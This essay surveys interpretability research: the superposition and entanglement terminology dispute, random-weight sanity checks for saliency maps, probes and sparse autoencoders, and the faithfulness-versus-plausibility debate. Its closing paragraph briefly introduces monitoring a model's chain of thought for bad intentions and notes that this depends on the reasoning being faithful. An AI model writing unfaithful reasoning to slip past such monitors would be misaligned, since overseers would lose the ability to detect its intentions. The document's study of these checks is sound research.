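In 2023 Casper published a twelve-part series on the Alignment Forum called "The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence". In the fifth part, Casper accuses the safety community's interpretability researchers of isolating themselves and of reinventing or renaming earlier work. A survey Casper had just co-written covered more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four drew substantially on research from the safety community.

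Casper's most detailed example concerns the terms "polysemantic", "superposition" and "entanglement". A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Casper argues that machine learning researchers had studied much the same thing under the name "entanglement" since about 2012, and that by 2022 they had produced enough work on how to undo it to fill a survey.

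Suppose that two neurons in a loan model carry an applicant's income *i* and debt *d* like this:

n₁ = i + d, n₂ = i − d

Both neurons respond to both quantities, so the representation is entangled, but no information is lost. Half the sum of the two neurons' activations gives the income, and half the difference gives the debt.

Now suppose that the same two neurons have to carry three concepts: late payment, mortgage and rural county. The network can give each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

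late payment = (1, 0), mortgage = (−½, √3/2), rural county = (−½, −√3/2)

To get the reading for a concept, we multiply the activations by its direction, entry by entry, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero. For an applicant with only a mortgage, the reading for mortgage is 1 and the other two are 0. If the applicant also lives in a rural county, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the readings for both concepts are ½ instead of 1. So the network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, provided that they seldom occur together.

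The second case, superposition, always involves entanglement because there are too few neurons for each concept to have its own. The income and debt example, however, is entangled without superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) makes the related point that the usual measures of disentanglement test whether parts of a representation are statistically independent, while superposition is about compression.

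"Polysemantic" is largely a new word for something researchers had already observed, while "superposition" adds a specific claim about its cause. That claim also had precedents. Casper found that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had used both "polysemous" and "superposition" in 2016 to describe word representations that combine several meanings.

Casper thinks Olah and his co-authors knew the entanglement literature. Their 2020 article mentioned it without citing it, and their later work discussed it much more thoroughly. If we judge by who cites whom, they count as having reached the point independently, though Casper, the article's strongest critic, doubts that they did.

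### The replies, and how much of the charge survives

Several commenters agreed with Casper. One added that causal scrubbing, the safety community's method for testing a proposed mechanism, closely resembled work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, and that the community seemed not to have engaged with that work.

Others objected, including one commenter who strongly downvoted the post because they thought reframing and reinventing had value in themselves. This is reasonable, since a new description can make an old problem tractable or attract people who would never have read the old papers. Casper replied that he accepted "the existence of productive reframing" but that in this case the new terms had caused "generational confusion and insularity". The 2022 work on superposition partly supports the commenter, because it turned a vague complaint about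 messy neurons into something researchers could build in a small model and study.

Another commenter did not think it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper answered that the different terminology had confused and limited him personally, and that disentanglement researchers had found useful ways to build more understandable networks while the safety community had not. The commenter replied that groups in one field normally use different words for the same thing, and that this differs from a group being cut off and wasting effort as a result, a distinction Casper's post had blurred. The commenter wanted to see a paper that presented as new something an earlier paper already contained, or a real case of avoidable confusion.

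Casper's post had already discussed the closest thing to such a paper. In 2022 Anthropic researchers had proposed a component that makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that each responds to fewer things. This kind of competition was an established idea, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used a version of it. Casper thought the paper discussed few of these precedents and so made the method look newer than it was. His criticism of the citations is fair, although the earlier work used a similar principle, not the same technique.

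Some of his other examples are weaker, such as his claim that the search for circuits reinvented program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to a specification. Commenters called this overstated and pointed out that mechanistic researchers had openly discussed the comparison with reverse-engineering software.

The best estimate of the time lost comes from Lee Sharkey, a mechanistic interpretability researcher who led the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. His *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) points to earlier work than Casper does. Neuroscientists had described polysemantic neurons as "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998, and had published on sparse coding, the basis of SAEs, in 1996. By Sharkey's account, Olah drew attention to polysemantic neurons in 2018, and several years passed without much visible progress before researchers tried sparse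 coding in 2022. When asked what followed from this, Sharkey replied that knowing the neuroscience might have saved some time, but not "a huge amount".

Sharkey's chronology would allow for a longer delay, perhaps three or four years. But the delay looks more avoidable in hindsight than it was, because nobody in 2018 could be sure that a technique from neuroscience would work on large language models. Sharkey also helped introduce the technique to these models, so he isn't a neutral judge of how hard it was to find.

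Casper's charge of poor citation and needless new vocabulary is well supported. His claim that this caused serious waste is plausible but unproven, because neither he nor his critics identified a project that researchers would have dropped if they had read the older work.

### Signs of convergence since 2024

Money and students had helped separate the groups, but later helped bring them together. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that NLP researchers were adopting the word "mechanistic" because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability and funders wanted to pay for it. By 2024, established NLP researchers were often among the speakers at meetings on the subject.

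Co-authorship also became more mixed. Sharkey and colleagues included company researchers, nonprofit staff and academics at MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Casper was one of them, and so was Geiger, whose work the commenter had said the community was overlooking. In August 2025 Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire held a joint meeting for academic and industry researchers. It was by invitation, but the organisers now invited Potts, a Stanford academic whose research the commenter had also given as an example of overlooked work. Potts published the discussion paper he had drafted for the meeting as *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025).

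Saphra is an author of the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, who write that scattered communities have "increasingly converged" under the name. The vocabulary is merging too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses "disentanglement" to mean converting polysemantic signals into separate concepts, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use it in much the same way.

Researchers still disagree about what the name covers. Barez and colleagues require a method to engage with a model's internals and to use an intervention that supports a causal claim, so a probe alone does not qualify. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include methods that only observe. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter test: explanations must concern the model itself, refer to things present in it, trace a causal process from end to end, and be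 falsifiable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the community still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### What the split says about the distance from HCI and STS

Mechanistic researchers initially did not read the work on NLP interpretability, even though both groups studied the same kind of model with largely the same methods and mathematics. A difference in subject therefore does not fully explain why mechanistic researchers seldom read HCI or STS.

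The older NLP papers were relevant to mechanistic researchers, even though the two groups had somewhat different concerns. NLP researchers often wanted to know about grammar, while mechanistic researchers worried about catastrophe, but a probe trained to detect deception needs the same safeguards as one trained to detect verbs.

The practical causes would have kept out HCI and STS at least as effectively. A reading list that starts in 2021 leaves out both the early work on probes and Miller and colleagues' 2017 article on social science. Researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to are also unlikely to meet sociologists.

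Differences in subject matter probably still account for part of the distance between critics of explainable AI and researchers who study model internals. Within about three years of the complaints on social media, NLP and mechanistic researchers were writing surveys together, but the survey that Saphra co-wrote still leaves HCI, law and STS out of its history of the field. Mechanistic researchers can immediately use a better method for testing probes, but it is much less obvious to them what to do with a study of how loan officers read explanations.

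## Explanations that look as good on an untrained network

Mechanistic researchers can probably use a criticism more easily when it comes with a test they can run on their own tools. In the clearest example, from 2018, a group based mainly at Google Brain replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and found that some popular saliency methods still produced almost the same maps. At about the same time, NLP researchers were finding a similar problem with probes. From 2025, researchers ran tests of this kind on SAEs and found that several of the scores they had used to judge SAEs were nearly as high when important parts were random.

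### Random weights behind a saliency map

Researchers had often judged saliency methods by how good the pictures looked. If the map for a photograph of a bird outlined the bird, it seemed to show what the classifier had used. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that does not rely on appearance:

1. Produce a saliency map for an image from a trained classifier.
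2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and produce the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and numerically. Rank correlation, for example, is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Suppose a bank scores applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt. The simplest saliency method, the gradient, gives the change in the score per unit increase in each input, which here is (2, −3). If random weights of −1 and 0.5 replace the originals, the explanation changes with them, to (−1, 0.5).

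If a method gave the same explanation for both models, it could not be explaining what the bank's model had learned, because everything the model learned is in its weights. The explanation might still reflect the applicant's file or how the model's layers connect, which does not change when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a method could provide information about a network's architecture, but they advise against using it for any task that depends on training, such as finding a model's errors.

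They also randomly shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the true labels. They liken this to randomly assigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

Gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It traces the output back through the layers, discarding negative values, and its maps hardly changed however many layers the team randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed too.

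The results for integrated gradients, another popular method, were mixed. In a large image classifier, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became scrambled almost at once. Methods of this type roughly multiply the gradient by the image, so the image shows through even when the gradient is noise.

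Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. For a network with one layer, they showed that neighbouring pixels in a uniform area activate the same pattern of neurons, while pixels at an edge activate a different one, so edges appear in the map whatever the weights are.

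Later work weakened the case against some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that a method's result depends on the images used. The researchers built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. One likely reason is that ordinary photographs usually have one prominent object, which almost any map will pick out.

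A method that fails on one dataset may therefore do better on another. Passing the test is also only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them. Researchers still use the test to screen new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image classifier and reports that randomising the weights changes the maps substantially.

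### Probes that memorise

Probe results can mislead in much the same way. Suppose a probe predicts parts of speech from a language model's activations with 95% accuracy. If it does as well on a network with random weights, its accuracy is not evidence that training taught the model grammar. NLP researchers were making this comparison by 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many badly designed probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

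A probe can predict a word's part of speech from an untrained network because random numbers can still identify the word. If "debt" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a flexible probe can memorise that this list goes with "noun".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by randomising the labels. They gave every word a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Six words are enough to show the effect:

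| Word | True label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| debt | noun | verb |
| income | noun | noun |
| county | noun | verb |
| owe | verb | noun |
| repay | verb | noun |
| lend | verb | verb |

A probe that stores a label for each word gets all six right on both the true task and the control task. A probe that can use only one direction in the activations, along which the network separates nouns from verbs, also gets all six true labels right. On the control task, the best it can do is call every noun a verb and every verb a noun, which gets four right, or 67%.

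Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It is 0 points for the probe that memorises and 33 for the simpler one. Both have perfect accuracy on the true labels, but only the simpler probe gives evidence about how the network organises words.

They found the same pattern in ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech. A linear probe, the simplest kind, reached 97.2% on the true labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way of restraining such probes, helped little. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, so it is unclear which layer represents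 grammar better.

Other NLP researchers soon objected to the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but points out that control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the best a probe can do is memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which penalises memorising without requiring researchers to tune the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control tasks made one probe look the least selective of those tested, while comparison with random networks suggested the opposite.

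Researchers have nonetheless kept using control tasks. In November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used them on probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would still work when copied elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have learned only to recognise position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

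### How language models grade features

A single SAE may produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine, and this created a new need for evaluation. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had a language model describe what each neuron in a network responds to, then scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Researchers soon applied this method to SAE features, and in 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced versions that need less compute because the model only gives yes-or-no answers.

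A typical procedure, often called AutoInterp, begins by collecting about 15 passages in which a feature is most active. A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "references to overdue payments". A model given only this description then reads 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. If it is right about 40 of the 50 active passages and 45 of the 50 inactive ones, the score is 85 / 100 = 0.85, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

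The score is useful because it penalises vague or mistaken descriptions. It does not test whether the network uses the feature, whether the network acquired it in training, or whether people find the description helpful.

### Features found in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test of random weights to SAEs. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

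- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with random weights in place of the learned ones, either throughout or everywhere except in the embeddings, which turn words into numbers and back;
- a control in which the weights stayed as trained, but each word entered as fresh random noise every time it occurred.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described the features, then had to pick out the passages in which the researchers had marked the correct words. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than to the control on measures of how accurately the SAE reconstructed the activations.

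The gap was wider in smaller models. This fits Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, in which automated scores separated a random network with only one layer from the trained one. A 2024 study of chess-playing models also found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks score well because language already has a sparse structure. Any passage contains only a few of all possible words. Write the concepts present in an input as a list *z*, mostly zeros, and let the matrix *D* hold one direction for each concept. The input to the network is then *x* = *Dz*. A random layer that multiplies this by a matrix *W* produces

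*Wx* = *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*

The list *z* is unchanged, and only the directions have moved. In the loan model with directions for late payment, mortgage and rural county, a random layer would change each direction, but applicants with only a mortgage would still lie along a single line, which an SAE could find again.

Real networks do more than multiply by matrices, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random two-layer networks. The outputs looked sparse even when the inputs were plain noise, which suggests that random networks create some of this structure as well as preserving it. The experiments don't show which effect matters more in transformers.

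The features themselves differed. In the random networks, a typical feature responded to one word or fragment. One was active on "papers", whether academic, legal or abrasive. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model described this feature as covering people or entities with authority over something. The trained network also had features that responded to one word or fragment, but one of its features covered several terms for economic development.

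Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same saliency map for a trained network and a random one, so the map could not be about what the network had learned. SAE explanations do differ between the two networks, and only their scores are alike. A description of the "papers" feature may even accurately describe what a random network does with the word. The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, but it does not show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless.

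### When part of the autoencoder is random

Another baseline keeps the language model as trained and randomises part of the SAE, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. An SAE's encoder decides which features are active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. If training an SAE discovers real features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat one whose encoder or decoder stays random.

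They tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three measures besides automated scores. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The table gives average results for one type of SAE at a middle layer of Gemma.

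| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the one with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. They suggest that, among more than 70,000 features, some will align with any given concept by chance.

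The paper's summary uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on all of them, so "match" is too strong. In 30 comparisons per measure, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. In about a third of the comparisons on the last two measures, the researchers could not show that training helped, which is still a poor result for a method meant to discover features.

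The baseline that did best is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. But a direction made of 0.8 parts of the starting point *r* and 0.6 parts of a perpendicular direction *f*,

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*,

satisfies this rule and has a similarity of 0.6 with *f*. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. A decoder under this rule can therefore learn a great deal about a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, and causal editing fell only to 0.681, but even this allows a similarity of 0.31. The SAE with a completely fixed decoder is a cleaner test, and it did clearly worse at causal editing in the table. Its encoder was still free to learn, however, so none of the baselines is a wholly random SAE.

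Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to check whether SAEs found them. One popular design explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. A revised version of the paper reports that a simpler design, TopK, recovered features much better. But on Gemma, partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one. The researchers infer that TopK's success was specific to the artificial data. It could equally mean that TopK finds real features but the standard measures can't detect them.

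Both teams narrowed their claims. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its current title refers to the metrics instead. Korznikov and colleagues first concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but their revision focuses on the weakness of the measures. The narrower claims fit the evidence better. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether SAEs are worth using by comparing them with simpler tools on practical tasks.

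### Measures that do separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues found one fairly simple measure that differs between trained and random models, the entropy of the words that activate a feature. Entropy is 0 bits if all the activity falls on one word, such as "papers", and log₂ 4 = 2 bits if it falls equally on four words, such as "late", "overdue", "missed" and "default". In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it generally stayed lower and did not rise with depth.

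High entropy alone is not a good sign, because the noise control had the highest entropy, with features that responded to many words for no reason. High entropy is more informative when combined with an accurate description, because only the trained model had features that were active on many different words and had descriptions that predicted when they would be active. An average score for the whole SAE hides these features among hundreds that each track a single word.

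In 2026 other researchers began testing the measures themselves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to annotated concepts fell sharply for both, as they should. Another existing measure, MS, barely changed on either of two image collections. A third, FMS, failed on one collection but not the other.

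Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, cite Korznikov and colleagues' baselines as one reason not to trust reconstruction alone. They measured how often a feature stays active when someone rephrases a passage without changing its meaning. In SAEs for GPT-2, allowing 128 features to be active at once instead of 32 improved reconstruction, but rare features stayed active less often, 49.7% of the time instead of 64.5%. A feature that marks only the word "papers" would probably become inactive when a paraphrase used "documents", so this measure might also distinguish trained networks from random ones.

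*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) still uses automated scores as its main numerical evidence that a network built to be sparse has interpretable neurons. An ordinary network scored 0.605, and the sparse network, which predicts text with the same accuracy, scored 43% higher. This comparison is better than a score alone because it shows that sparsity helps. Comparing the trained sparse network with an untrained sparse network would show how much of the score came from learning.

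### Who raised the criticism, and how late SAE researchers applied it

Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues for the principle that researchers should compare a method's output on a trained model with its output on a random one. Judging by citations, mechanistic researchers took up this criticism and credited its source.

Korznikov and colleagues are harder to classify. Their title echoes *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and both papers end with a hope for more rigorous evaluation and a disclaimer that they are not passing a verdict on existing methods. Korznikov and colleagues do not cite the 2018 paper, but they do cite Heap and colleagues, who cite it. The resemblance makes it hard to believe that they reached the point independently, so their debt to the 2018 paper is better described as indirectly credited. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept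 Annotations* instead credits research on disentanglement, which Casper had accused the safety community of neglecting.

The criticism came from technical XAI researchers, so its success is weak evidence of whether mechanistic researchers listen to critics from HCI, law or STS. Researchers could respond to it by running the same code again on a different set of weights, without changing their aim or audience.

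The delay depends on which dates one chooses. Guided backpropagation and SAEs each have a fairly clear starting date, but the dates for probes are approximate.

| Tool | Early use | Test against random weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | December 2014 | October 2018 | Nearly 4 years |
| Probes for language models | 2016 | 2018 | About 2 years |
| SAEs for language models with many layers | Autumn 2023 | January 2025 | About 15 months |

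The last delay would be about two years if counted from the first forum report on SAEs for superposition, in December 2022. The test with partly random SAEs followed in February 2026, more than two years after SAEs became popular. Adebayo and colleagues' paper was five years old when SAEs became popular, so the idea was available from the start. Even so, researchers tested SAEs sooner than others had tested guided backpropagation.

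Ignorance of the earlier criticism probably doesn't explain the delay. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the 2018 paper among the work that led to the scepticism Olah had in mind when he named the field. Anthropic's researchers also included a random network in 2023, and the check gave a reassuring result on a model with one layer. The following year, companies trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Heap and colleagues later showed that the reassuring result did not hold for larger networks.

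## Explanations that convince without being true to the model

An explanation can pass the randomisation tests and convince everyone who reads it, yet still misdescribe what the trained network did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to evaluate an explanation's faithfulness to the model separately from its plausibility to people. Both terms were already in use, but many researchers conflated them or did not say which they were measuring.

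Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the defendant may suffer legal consequences for reasons that played no part in the prediction. An implausible explanation would at least make the judge suspicious.

### Why asking people measures only plausibility

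Suppose loan officers read that a model refused an applicant "because of two late payments", and they rate this explanation 9 out of 10. Their rating reflects how well the reason fits their own idea of a sensible refusal, because they can't see whether the model used the late payments or the applicant's county. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could judge that would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons written by experts has the same flaw, because a model can reach a decision, especially a wrong one, for reasons no expert would give.

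HCI researchers often measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one, but this doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the model assesses 100 loan applications and gets 80 right. An officer who follows its advice when words are highlighted, and does the opposite when punctuation is highlighted, gets all 100 right. The highlighting improves the officer's decisions, but it contains no information about how the model reached its decisions.

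The example is extreme, but even a weak link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right would improve people's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring for its own sake, and object only to treating it as evidence of faithfulness.

### Explanations with nothing in them

HCI researchers have tested how much of an explanation's effect depends on its content. They borrowed the idea from a psychology experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when given the "placebic" reason "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

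In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) repeated the idea with a mobile app that recommends meals. Their 30 participants planned a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. At lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs, and saw how certain each recommendation was.

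| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. The strong agreement in the last group suggests that content had some effect, but groups of ten are too small to tell. The salad result could also be due to chance. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen it whatever they read, all four would end up in the placebic group about once in 23 tries. All the participants had a background in IT, so they were probably better than most people at noticing an empty explanation.

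The app was also a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. Even the "real" explanations described calculations that never took place, so the experiment compared explanations that were more or less plausible, but none that were faithful. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies use placebic explanations as a baseline, because if a new explanation produces no more trust than an empty one, its content isn't responsible for the trust.

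An explanation's appearance can also make people trust a system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. Those who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. A faithful explanation of a model that uses strange methods could therefore lead people to reject good advice.

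### Is attention an explanation?

NLP researchers argued over the same distinction in 2019. Many language models of the time had an attention layer, which gives each word in a text a weight. The model bases its prediction on the weighted sum of its internal representations of the words. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the result as an explanation of the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested in two ways whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They first checked whether the weights agreed with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is removed. The agreement was mostly weak for models that read the text in order. They then changed the weights, kept the rest of the model fixed, and measured how the prediction changed. For one film review, the model gave "waste" a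 high weight and put the chance that the review was positive at 0.01. They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" but gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model scores each word, takes the weighted sum *s* and predicts a positive review with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Because the model reads the words in order, both forwards and backwards, its representation of each word can absorb the tone of the whole sentence. The scores for "what", "a" and "waste" might then be −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7:

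- weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8: *s* = −4.67, probability 0.01
- weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1: *s* = −4.53, probability 0.01

In a model that scores each word separately, the scores might be 0, 0 and −6, and the same change in weights would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.35. In line with this, Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much more closely with other measures in a simple model that processes each word on its own.

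*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that the parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, so swapping in new weights for one review at a time may produce behavior that no trained model would show. The paper also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, which the existence of an alternative doesn't make false.

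"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. One fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the models did almost as well as before, so they didn't need attention and it could hardly explain their predictions. Another trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. A third gave a model's weights to a simpler network that looks at each word alone. On film reviews this network scored 0.905 out of 1, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal ones, so the original weights held information about which words matter.

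Finally, they trained entire models to make the same predictions as the originals with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found one review at a time. The simpler network usually performed poorly with the new weights, scoring only 0.700 on film reviews with one set.

The dispute was friendly and settled a fair amount. Jain and Wallace thanked their critics for comments and revised the paper, and the critics thanked them for their code. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention agrees poorly with other measures, and that anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights should be cautious. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith had independently reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), which describes the weights as noisy predictors of importance. But Jain and Wallace's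 title was too strong, because trained weights carry information about which words matter. Whether they explain a prediction depends on the model, the task and whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

The criticism changed later practice. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several modifications to attention that researchers proposed in response. Wiegreffe, who had co-written the reply, reports with Saphra that mechanistic researchers still present attention patterns much like saliency maps but more often check them by intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues cite both sides of the debate in their history of the field and compare it to the earlier debate over saliency maps. Judging by the written record, mechanistic researchers took up this criticism and credited it.

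### A neuron that changes its meaning

Explanations of single neurons can also mislead, because the same neuron can seem to mean different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to people asking what songs meant. On passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with the dates of historical events. In novels, they described characters handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

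Any of these labels would have convinced someone who looked at only one source. Across four collections of text, the neurons the team examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random selections. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activations, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was special.

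Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activations, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and some annotators see patterns much more readily than others. The first two can be compared to geography. People in the northernmost towns of Italy mostly speak German, and many in the northernmost villages of Finland speak Sámi, but "north" doesn't mean either language. Neighbours tend to share a language, so the people who live furthest north in a country will probably have something in common.

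The study found that for roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs in a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would produce, so the study doesn't show that directions in BERT are meaningless.

The warning applies to SAEs, because automated descriptions of their features also start from the passages that activate them most strongly. Testing a description on new passages helps only if the passages come from more than one collection. Mechanistic researchers took up this warning too, and credited the study, but they disagree about how far it extends. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), whose main supervisor was Neel Nanda, cites the study and borrows the phrase "interpretability illusion". It argues that changing the activations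 along a chosen direction and watching the output can also mislead. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the 2023 paper's definition would count some perfectly good explanations as illusions, though they agree that its examples advanced the field.

### Testing written reasoning with a hidden hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is the most plausible kind of explanation so far because it reads like a person thinking aloud. Safety researchers hope to monitor it for signs of bad intentions, which works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

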